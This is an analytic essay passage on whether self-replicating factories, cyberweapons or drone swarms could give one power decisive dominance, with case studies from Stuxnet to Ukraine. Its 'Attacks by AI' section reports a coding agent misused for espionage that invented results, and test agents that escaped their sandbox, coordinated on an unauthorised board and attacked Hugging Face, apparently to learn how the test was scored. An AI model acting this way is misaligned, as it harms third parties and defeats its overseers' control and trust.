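Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because the cost of making something usually falls as producers make more of it. They estimate that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubles after every three, starting from a doubling time of a year, the 100-tonne factory reaches a billion tonnes in about six years instead of 23. They think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

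Mining is the least convincing objection, because it is only about 1 percent of output and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Copper ore has become poorer, from 2 percent metal in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Energy matters more. Binder calculates that an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, and that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time towards two years.

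Chip-making machines could be a tighter limit than either. In the comments on Binder's first part, a reader argued that extra money might not speed up an industry so complex, with such long lead times. Binder was sceptical because chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he admitted he had not looked into it in detail. A small share is weak evidence that chips would not be a limit. The ball-bearing industry was also a small part of Germany's economy, and German factories coped with its loss only because they had stocks and substitutes, whereas a robot's processor has no substitute.

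The need for experiments limits the later acceleration. Binder's yearly doubling needs no new science beyond the AI and robots themselves, but doubling in weeks does, and engineers would have to build and test the new machines. Davidson and Hadshar extend today's cost trends from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion. Their cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days and their aggressive one less than a second, so the calculation is a poor guide to how fast growth could become. They call their work a rough research note and say one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else.

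### Robots building robots in 2026

Robots have helped build robots for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc runs a plant near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other robots, reportedly for weeks at a time without supervision. But people design, install and repair the machines, and other companies supply the chips, magnets and raw metal. No known factory comes close to making everything needed to build a copy of itself.

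Humanoid robots are becoming cheap, but their abilities are still limited. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder's examples of the best current skills are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and he does not think AI is close to doing everything a skilled employee can. The world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by May 2025, and the most recent doubling in the number of robots of all kinds took six years.

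### Would defenders see it in time?

Self-replicating machines need energy, land and materials. Suppose a tonne of machinery takes 50 gigajoules to make, roughly as much as a tonne of car does. The desert factory adds 500 million tonnes in its last doubling. Suppose its neighbours first notice it when it reaches a million tonnes, with ten doublings left.

| Doubling time | From 100 tonnes to a billion | Warning after a million tonnes | Power used in the last doubling |
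|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 23 years | 10 years | 4 percent of humanity's present use |
| One month | 23 months | 10 months | Half of humanity's present use |
| One week | 5 months | 10 weeks | Twice humanity's present use |

If the machines doubled every month, the solar farms needed to power the last stage of growth would cover an area about the size of Spain, which nobody could hide. The million tonnes of machinery would be easier to disguise, because a large steelworks is about as big, and a 10,000-tonne factory would look like any other. Inspectors would do better to watch what a plant buys and sells, because a plant that grows while selling almost nothing is suspicious.

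Ten months is longer than Britain needed to field proper sweepers against the magnetic mine, but far too short to build a rival industry from nothing. Defenders could bomb the factory, but destroying 99 percent of it would set it back by less than seven doublings, so they would have to keep returning, as the Allies did at Leuna. They would do best to attack early, when they are least sure that an attack is justified. If the factory's owner has nuclear weapons, they might not dare to attack at all.

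Rivals can also watch growth for years without stopping it. China's share of world manufacturing rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to about 30 percent two decades later, and no rival bombed its factories to stop it. An industrial explosion would probably start the same way, as an investment boom that sells useful products. Binder thinks bans would be hard to sustain because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

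### One technology or a whole economy

Davidson and Hadshar think a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. That depends on how fast its industry grows, how early it starts, and how much industry the others start with. If a country's industry doubles every year and it starts two years before an equal rival, it has four times the rival's output when the rival begins. If the rival instead starts with four times as much industry, the two are level at that point.

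At a doubling time of about a year, the existing economy matters at least as much as the invention. A state with many factories can convert them to making robots, while a small state with a 100-tonne seed has 23 doublings to go. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian country might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. The winner would have a superior economy, and then a superior army made of whatever its factories produced, such as drones. That may well be enough to dominate the world, but the winner would have gained power in the ordinary way, only much faster.

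If self-replicating machines could make nearly all of their own parts and double in number every few weeks, a two-year head start would outweigh the size of any existing economy until land or energy ran out. A weak owner could then overtake strong ones. The machines' factories could also build machines to serve as the inspectors and guards needed to hold a defeated world, which the atomic bomb could not provide. This technology would come closer than the others considered so far to being decisive on its own. Nobody has shown that machines able to make chips, motors and power plants can double that fast.

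## Cyberweapons

Software can copy itself as fast as a network can carry it, and it needs no raw materials or factories because it runs on machines its victims have built. In January 2003, the Slammer worm (a program that spreads between computers without human help) doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds. It reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers within ten minutes, far faster than any epidemic or factory could grow. But Slammer mostly knocked out cash machines and delayed some flights. Administrators cleared it within days by restarting their computers and installing a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

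### The electronic Pearl Harbor

In *Information Warfare* (1994), the security analyst Winn Schwartau recalls telling a committee of the US Congress on 27 June 1991 that the country's computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials soon took up the phrase, and CIA director John Deutch warned of such an attack in 1996 (Techdirt, *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*). Schwartau acknowledged in 2000 that no such attack had happened. In 2003 Jim Lewis, a former Clinton administration official, pointed out that the world had seen more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since he first heard the phrase in 1995, but no comparable headlines about cyberterrorism (Government Executive, *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'*, 2003).

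In the best-known warning about cyberattacks, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), US Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid. His most destructive scenarios, a "cyber Pearl Harbor", combined several such attacks with a physical attack on the country, so they did not rely on cyberweapons alone. His main real example was Shamoon, a virus that had ruined 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco two months earlier. Aramco had to replace the computers, but it kept pumping oil because separate systems ran the wells.

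*Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of how Americans used the analogy from 1991 to 2016, found that government officials were mainly responsible for fears of a catastrophic cyberattack and often offered little evidence. Still, the 35 years without such an attack are weaker evidence against the danger than they seem, because the states most able to carry one out have had little reason to and would have faced retaliation.

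### Why sceptics expect little from code

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that cyberwar has never happened and probably never will. He counted as war only a political act of force that is potentially lethal and serves some further purpose. The war scholar John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2012) that an act of war need not kill anyone. Much of this dispute is about the definition of war. A weapon that disarmed a country without killing anyone would still be decisive, whether or not its use counted as war.

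Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argues that cyberattacks alone cannot conquer a country and usually cannot coerce one. Cyberweapons, like other covert capabilities, are hard to use as threats, because an attacker who proves he has one shows the victim what to repair. Anonymity also hurts the attacker, because a victim cannot concede to someone it cannot identify. The damage from an actual attack is usually temporary, and the attacker gains from it only if he has troops or other means to exploit it before the victim recovers. Gartzke therefore expects cyberweapons to help countries that are already strong.

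Jon Lindsay reached a similar view by studying Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. According to a Cato Institute summary, his 2013 article disputes the common claims that the internet favours weaker states, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that deterrence is weak in cyberspace. Stuxnet's makers needed superb intelligence about one building. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) reports a security expert's joke that they probably knew the shoe size of the people at the keyboards.

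Lennart Maschmeyer turned these observations into a general theory in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A hacker works by making the victim's own systems do something they were not meant to do. This takes time, because he must first learn how those systems work without being detected. If he hurries, he understands less and is more likely to be caught or to cause effects he didn't intend. If he tries to do more damage, he has to reach more systems or more sensitive ones, which takes longer or reduces his control. An attacker who gains speed, intensity or control therefore tends to lose some of the other two.

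Believers in cyberweapons answer that sceptics judge them by the wrong standard. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, Lindsay and Lucas Kello argued over Kello's claim that cyberweapons let states seriously harm each other without going to war. Lindsay thought Kello gave too much weight to the technology itself. A chapter in Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017) maintains that a digital Pearl Harbor "makes sense" and is possible. An aggressor who wants only a neighbour's territory may be content to use a cyberattack to delay the neighbour's allies for a week. This is a good reason to fear cyberattacks, but the aggressor in this case also has an army at the border, so the cyberattack is not decisive on its own.

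### What the attacks did

| Operation | Effect | Duration | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, to 2010 | About 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges broken | Iran replaced them within about a year | Spread to about 100,000 computers, but harmed almost none outside the plant |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours | Good |
| Kyiv's grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's demand cut | About an hour | Probably failed to do the damage intended |
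| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers wiped at companies in dozens of countries | Days to months | Lost |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems disabled across Europe | Weeks for many users | Partial |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile subscribers cut off | Days | Good |

Stuxnet, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, took years to prepare. It made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years, and Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The 2025 bombing did far more to stop enrichment.

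The attacks on Ukraine's grid fit Maschmeyer's theory well. Russian hackers spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies before opening their circuit breakers in December 2015. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The attack a year later used more automated software, and some analysts think it was meant to disable protective equipment so that the grid would damage itself when operators restored power. If so, the attack was more dangerous than its hour-long blackout suggests, but the outcome also shows how hard it was to achieve the stronger effect.

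NotPetya did far more harm. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies and back into Russia. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, the most for any cyberattack at the time and about one eight-thousandth of the world's annual output. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one copy of a database that its whole network needed offline, and that copy was the only one to survive. A company without a surviving copy might have taken much longer to recover.

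About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled the Viasat satellite service that Ukrainian forces used. They also wiped computers in many government offices. But Ukraine had other means of communication and had begun moving government data to servers abroad. In April its defenders stopped a cyberattack meant to black out an area with about two million people. Russia had the world's most experienced grid hackers, yet from October it relied on missiles and drones to attack the grid. Russia may have wanted the grid intact at first, and Ukraine had eight years of practice against Russian hackers and a great deal of foreign help. Still, the choice suggests that Russian commanders thought explosives were more effective.

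### One bad update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Most of the crashed computers could no longer fetch a correction over the internet, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete a file, often by hand. After six days about 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

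An attacker who took over such an update could probably reach as many computers as quickly, and would do much more damage. CrowdStrike's mistake left the data intact, and its engineers told everyone how to repair it. A deliberate attack could erase disks and backups, and might hit several suppliers at once, so that the companies that normally send repairs needed help themselves. Six days is therefore close to the best that defenders can hope for, and NotPetya is a better guide to what a company faces after its computers are wiped. CrowdStrike also shows a drawback of quick defence, because one mistake or one intruder can break millions of machines in an hour through the same channel that a company uses to protect them.

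### Attacks by AI

The sceptics' arguments depend heavily on the skilled labour an attack requires. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how quickly AI is taking over that labour. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it got into only a few of the targets and invented results that its operators had to check.

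In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, and none completed the attack. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models finished six or seven attempts in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it, finished one in ten.

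If an AI breaks into a network of this kind 65 percent of the time, it has practically no chance of getting into all of 100 such networks with one attempt at each. With five independent attempts at each, the chance rises to about 59 percent, and with ten to over 99 percent. At £65 an attempt, ten attempts at each network would cost £65,000 in total. An attacker could therefore cheaply gain the reliability needed to hit many targets at once.

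The calculation overstates the attacker's chances. The simulated network was weakly defended, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and a well-patched network that resists the first attempt may resist the tenth for the same reason. The National Cyber Security Centre also found current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI mostly exploits familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and does not yet break into systems with sound basic security.

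That conclusion may already be out of date for the best models. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined this level as a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities. The rating is the company's own judgement of what the model can do to individual systems, and does not measure what it could do to a country.

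The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is evidence from outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI recognised its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

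Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", since people had disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right that people were responsible, but an owner who did not notice for days that his agents were attacking a stranger could hardly rely on them to attack only one enemy's networks. AI has clearly loosened the limit on speed that Maschmeyer described, and this incident suggests that control may still suffer.

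### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost an average of about $152, so finding and repairing flaws has become cheap for defenders as well.

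Direct contests between attackers and defenders are rarer. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own computer while breaking into the other team's identical one. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54 percent of cases, while attackers gained access in 28 percent. But many repairs broke the service the computer was meant to provide. Defenders both repaired a flaw and kept everything running in only 24 percent of cases, and in 15 percent they also kept the intruder out. The study found no significant difference between attack and defence on these stricter measures. With only 46 team results and a 2025 model, it could easily have missed a real difference.

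These defenders also had full control of a single machine and permission to change it immediately, which few real defenders have. A hospital has to check that a patch will not stop its scanners. A water company may be able to update a pump controller only when the pump is off, and the controller's manufacturer may no longer exist. By the time of the NotPetya attack, Microsoft's patch for one of the flaws it used had been available for 105 days, but many companies had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords to spread to patched computers on the same network.

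*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Many were protected because they were not worth a skilled hacker's time. Cheap AI attacks remove that protection, and with faster attack tools, even matching today's best defenders would not be enough. In terms of the timing condition, AI is cutting the time needed to devise a countermeasure to minutes, but fielding it still takes weeks or years, as with the magnetic mine.

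Some defenders may also lose their tools. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning.

### Without a physical follow-up

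An attacker who blacks out a country for a week has only that long to exploit the blackout. If he has no troops ready, the victims restore the power, study the attack, and try to find and punish whoever was responsible. To win with cyberweapons alone, he would have to make the damage last, repeat it indefinitely, or frighten the victims into obeying him.

Code can do lasting damage by breaking machines. In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. An attacker who used code to wreck hundreds of large transformers could cause blackouts lasting many months. Nobody has come close to that, and an attacker would have to study and overcome each power company's own mixture of equipment and safety devices. AI could make that study much faster. Such an attack would ruin the country's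 economy, as Germany's was ruined in 1945, but its army would have its own generators and its missiles might still work. Whether hackers could disable nuclear forces is a separate question.

Repeated attacks look more promising with AI than they did with human hackers. Anthropic said that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with thousands of unknown flaws could use one after another. This also weakens Gartzke's point about threats, since the attacker could demonstrate one flaw and keep the rest. But defenders with a similar model would be finding many of the same flaws. Victims can also disconnect, as Ukraine's engineers did when they ran substations by hand. Disconnecting banks and freight companies would badly hurt a rich country's economy, but it would also stop the attacker from reaching them.

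On this evidence, a temporary effect cannot be decisive without a physical follow-up, which would require the attacker's own army or an ally's. *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013), a reply to Stone, observes that code can hurt people only through the machines it controls. The one exception would be a country whose weapons and factories were robots on a network, because an intruder who took them over would not need an army of his own. That exception does not yet apply, because in 2026 human soldiers, whom a hacker cannot take over, still do most of the work of holding territory.

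## Drone swarms

An attacker that cannot hack a human soldier can still send a drone with a grenade to follow him into his trench. Proponents of the dominance doctrine think a superintelligence might use huge coordinated swarms of these drones.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other in flight, so that no drone needs its own pilot. If one finds a radar, others attack it from several sides, and if one crashes, another takes over its target. Chinese companies have flown more than 10,000 drones in a single light show, but these were not a swarm, because each drone followed a path that a computer had planned beforehand and could not have reacted to an enemy. An army that uses one pilot per drone needs 10,000 trained pilots to attack with 10,000 drones at once, a limit that coordination by AI would remove.

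The war in Ukraine has shown what drones can do in large numbers, but few have flown in swarms. The American think tank CNAS (2024) found that both sides' drones mostly had human pilots and were not broadly networked. By 2025 Ukrainian units were reportedly using software that let groups of three to eight drones divide up an attack. In October 2026 Ukraine was still developing larger AI swarms, with British help (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

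### Batteries, weather and delivery

A small four-rotor drone needs very roughly 200 watts to keep each kilogram in the air, and a good lithium battery stores about 200 watt-hours per kilogram. If the battery makes up a third of the drone's weight, the drone can fly for 20 minutes, or 20 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. A drone made of nothing but battery would fly 60 kilometres at that speed. A heavier warhead leaves less weight for the battery, which shortens the flight.

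A drone needs much less power to fly on wings than on rotors, and petrol holds about 60 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, although a small engine wastes most of it. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, has wings and a petrol engine. It can carry a 50-kilogram warhead more than 1,000 kilometres, but it weighs about 200 kilograms and costs tens of thousands of dollars. The cheap drones that a country can make by the million have to start close to their targets, so a larger vehicle, such as a truck or ship, must carry them there, and defenders can attack it.

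Fog blinds cameras, and cold drains batteries. Most drones also depend on a radio link. In his September 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre described the drones he had seen in Ukraine as completely dependent on the link to their operators.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces that had held Nagorno-Karabakh since the 1990s, and won in 44 days. It published videos of drones destroying tanks and trucks, and many commentators concluded that drones had decided the war.

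Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagree, in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. Drones did destroy about 60 Armenian air-defence systems early in the war, but not on their own. Azerbaijan flew old Antonov biplanes, converted to remote control, over Armenian lines as bait. When the Armenians switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions to missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. Turkish equipment jammed other radars. Most of Armenia's air defences dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and Armenian troops moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight. Defenders in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same types of drone.

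Armenia later fielded better jammers and missiles, and the drones became less effective, but too late to change the outcome. Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much on defence as Armenia, and Turkey gave it drones, equipment and skilled operators. Infantry won the most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched five days through forests and ravines to the town of Shusha and took it from some 2,000 Armenian troops, while fog kept the drones away. Armenia accepted defeat soon afterwards.

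The article makes a good case that Azerbaijan would probably have won without drones, though more slowly and with heavier losses. The fog at Shusha is weaker evidence for this than it seems, since drones had already spent weeks destroying the defenders' vehicles and supplies elsewhere. Calcara's team also studied only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. The article argued that weaker sides had not turned to drones to make up for their weakness, but it was published in spring 2022, just before Ukraine did so.

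### Millions of drones in Ukraine

People were sceptical when President Zelensky first promised that Ukraine would make a million drones a year. In July 2026 he said it was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera.

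Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports a Ukrainian defence ministry claim that its drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026, or about 1,000 a day. Units film every hit, and a state body checks the videos. But units can exchange points earned for confirmed hits for equipment, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, and no outsider has audited the count. The ministry did not say what share of all Russian casualties this was. In early 2025 a senior Ukrainian lawmaker estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties in both armies.

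Together, these claims imply that Ukraine makes about 27 drones for every Russian soldier its drones kill or wound. Many drones scout, attack vehicles or shoot down other drones, so this ratio is not a hit rate, but it suggests that a million drones would cause far fewer than a million casualties.

Russian assault groups once numbered in the dozens but have adapted and now often consist of only a few men, according to a Ukrainian soldier quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The analyst Mykola Beleskov, summarised in Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026), credits Ukrainian drones with slowing the Russian offensive, partly by destroying the reconnaissance drones that direct Russian fire, but does not claim that they decide the war. Nearly five years after the invasion, neither army has defeated the other, though both have more drones than any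 earlier army.

### Jammers, cables and interceptors

Each improvement in drones or defences has led to another. The dates are approximate, because both sides tried most of these methods in small numbers first.

| Method | Widespread from | What it did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | 2022–23 | Cut the link between pilot and drone | Short range; works only on the right frequencies |
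| Fibre-optic control | 2024 (Russia), 2025 (Ukraine) | Sent signals down a thin glass cable, which jammers cannot affect | The cable adds weight and can snag or break |
| Onboard guidance | 2024–25 | Let the drone steer itself over the last few hundred metres | Can lose its target among trees or smoke |
| Interceptor drones | 2025–26 | Destroyed other drones cheaply in the air | Too slow for jet-powered drones |
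| Jet-powered attack drones | Summer 2026 | Outran most interceptors | More expensive; aircraft and guns can still hit them |

In April 2024 a Ukrainian state agency held a competition for interceptors that could catch targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). By May 2026 interceptors were destroying more than 3,500 Russian drones a month. Ukraine's reported interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026).

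Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), which reports an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to expect them. Ukraine's General Staff says its forces have shot down nearly 60 percent of the newest jet-powered type over three months, and up to 80 percent in some attacks, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. If 60 percent are shot down, 600 of 1,500 jet drones get through, the same number as from 6,000 slower drones if 90 percent are shot down.

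As in the race over mines and radar at sea, the defender's response worked until the attacker changed the weapon. The interceptors took about two years to go from a competition to wide use, and Russia partly countered them within months of their success. CNAS thought drones had given neither side a decisive advantage, partly because so much of the technology is commercial that each side can quickly buy or copy what the other invents.

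### The airfield raid of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian airfields with 117 small drones hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins and sent across Russia by truck. One airfield was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The trucks stopped near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the last few kilometres, past air defences designed to stop aircraft and missiles from abroad. The operation took about eighteen months to prepare.

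Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated about 20 hit and about 10 destroyed, and analysts studying satellite images counted roughly a dozen destroyed. The Ukrainian claim looks high even allowing for aircraft that were hit but not destroyed. The losses included long-range bombers that Russia no longer makes. Within a week, other Russian bombers were launching missiles at Ukraine again. Russia dispersed its aircraft and began searching trucks.

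Each drone in this successful raid had its own pilot, connected through Russia's mobile phone network, so the drones were not a swarm. The planners' achievement was getting drones with a range of a few kilometres to a target thousands of kilometres away.

A larger version of the raid is the most plausible way for drones to win a war quickly. The raid used about two dozen drones per truck, so a million would need more than 40,000 trucks. A purpose-built shipping container might hold 1,000 folded drones, so a million would fit in 1,000 containers, fewer than the port of Shanghai handles in an hour. A large exporter could hide that many. But it would have to keep the batteries charged and keep the plan secret for months across dozens of ports and warehouses, where one customs officer could expose it.

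### The cost of shooting one down

Estimates of a Shahed's price range from about $20,000 to $50,000, so take $35,000. A modern missile for the American Patriot air-defence system costs about $4 million. Defence24 puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $1,000 to $2,000. Suppose that one Patriot missile is enough to stop a Shahed, but that stopping one with interceptor drones takes three, at $2,000 each.

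| Defence | Cost per Shahed destroyed | Compared with the Shahed's price |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | About 114 times |
| Interceptor drones | $6,000 | About one-sixth |

The interceptors would cost less than their target as long as each success took no more than 17 attempts, but a defender rarely has time for that many.

Because of this ratio, nobody can defend a country against massed drones with expensive missiles alone. Supply is an even stronger constraint. Defence24 reports that Russia builds 5,800 attack drones a month, while the maker of the newest Patriot missile delivered roughly 600 in 2025. At one missile per drone, a year's output of those missiles would be enough for about three days of Russian drone production.

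The ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a power station. The ratio also omits the cost of the radars and trained crews that interceptors need. A rich country can afford to outspend a poor attacker for a long time.

### Quantity, quality and hiding

In January 2026 Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND published a study of how AI could change war. They think large numbers of cheap machines could gain a significant edge over a few excellent ones, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

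The argument uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War model of combat in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives the study's example, in which 300 autonomous fighters that shoot down nine enemies for every loss face 950 simpler ones. The first side's strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the second side's is 950², or 902,500, so the simpler aircraft win. The study also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If the same ratio applied here, the 950 would cost as much as about 200 of the better aircraft, so the winner would also have spent a third less.

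This result depends on every aircraft being able to attack any enemy. If they can only meet in small groups, strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square, and the better aircraft win easily, by 2,700 to 950. The study treats a quality gap of nine to one as about the largest that a sophisticated opponent would face, which is roughly the advantage Germany's Me 262 jet had over American propeller fighters. A superintelligence might exceed it, but under the square law even an advantage of 100 to one would lose to slightly more than ten times the numbers. Better design alone is therefore an expensive way to beat a country with many factories.

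AI should also make forces easier to find, by combining data from many sensors quickly. RAND's team expects defenders to respond with AI that plans deception, such as decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for when no satellite is overhead. One of its reasons, that combining sensor data perfectly is mathematically intractable, is fairly weak because an army needs only a good enough answer. Its better reason is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. In Syria in 2020, according to Calcara and colleagues, Turkey located Syrian soldiers through their phones and lost much of its advantage when the soldiers stopped using them.

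The other two competitions concern command and cyberwarfare. The study predicts that armies will keep a mixture of central and local command, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not. It argues that AI could eventually favour cyber defenders by letting them write software with fewer flaws. It advises the United States to expect capable opponents who adapt, and not to rely on being first with AI for an unassailable lead.

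### Could drones kill everyone?

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) showed palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill people one by one. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study extreme risks, asked whether such weapons could wipe out humanity. They thought autonomous weapons would become a global catastrophic risk if four conditions were met: advanced AI arrived late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind, and the world's armies started building swarms as strategic weapons against civilians. They concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to become an existential risk but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

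The evidence since then mostly supports them. A simple FPV drone still costs several hundred dollars, and defences have kept up fairly well. Ukraine uses 27 drones per casualty. At that rate, attacking eight billion people would take more than 200 billion drones, or over 20,000 years of Ukraine's current output. The true number would be smaller, because civilians without jammers or trenches would be easier targets than soldiers. But walls and closed doors stop small drones, and survivors would learn to stay indoors.

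A far smaller number of drones could still be a weapon of mass destruction. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay on autonomous weapons, argues that some types can be scaled up to that level and that states may be quicker to use them than nuclear weapons. It also raises the concern that they could start or escalate a nuclear war. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke discuss barriers to using swarms for mass killing and treat the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons as a separate danger. Escalation seems the more realistic route to a global catastrophe, because it requires only a few bad decisions and weapons that already exist.

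### When both sides have swarms

Against an opponent with no drones or jammers, a large swarm could be as one-sided as the Maxim guns were at Omdurman. Against an opponent with AI-guided drones of its own, the first advantage would be in software, because a side whose drones needed no pilots could launch far more at once than a side that still had to train a pilot for each. This could win battles, but software is easy to steal or copy, and the opponent would already have the drones to run it on. After that, the two sides would be competing to build and replace drones, and the one with the stronger economy, with more factories, batteries and chips, would have the better chance.

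A swarm is also vulnerable to common-mode failure, because all its drones probably run the same software. One trick that makes them misidentify targets could defeat them all. The owner could use several different programs, but that would make the drones harder to coordinate.

Swarms can threaten individuals without destroying the city around them, so they might eventually help occupy a defeated country. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its surviving defenders using only drones and ground robots. For now, these machines need people nearby to recharge, repair and resupply them, and those people are in range of the other side's drones.

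## A disarming strike on nuclear forces

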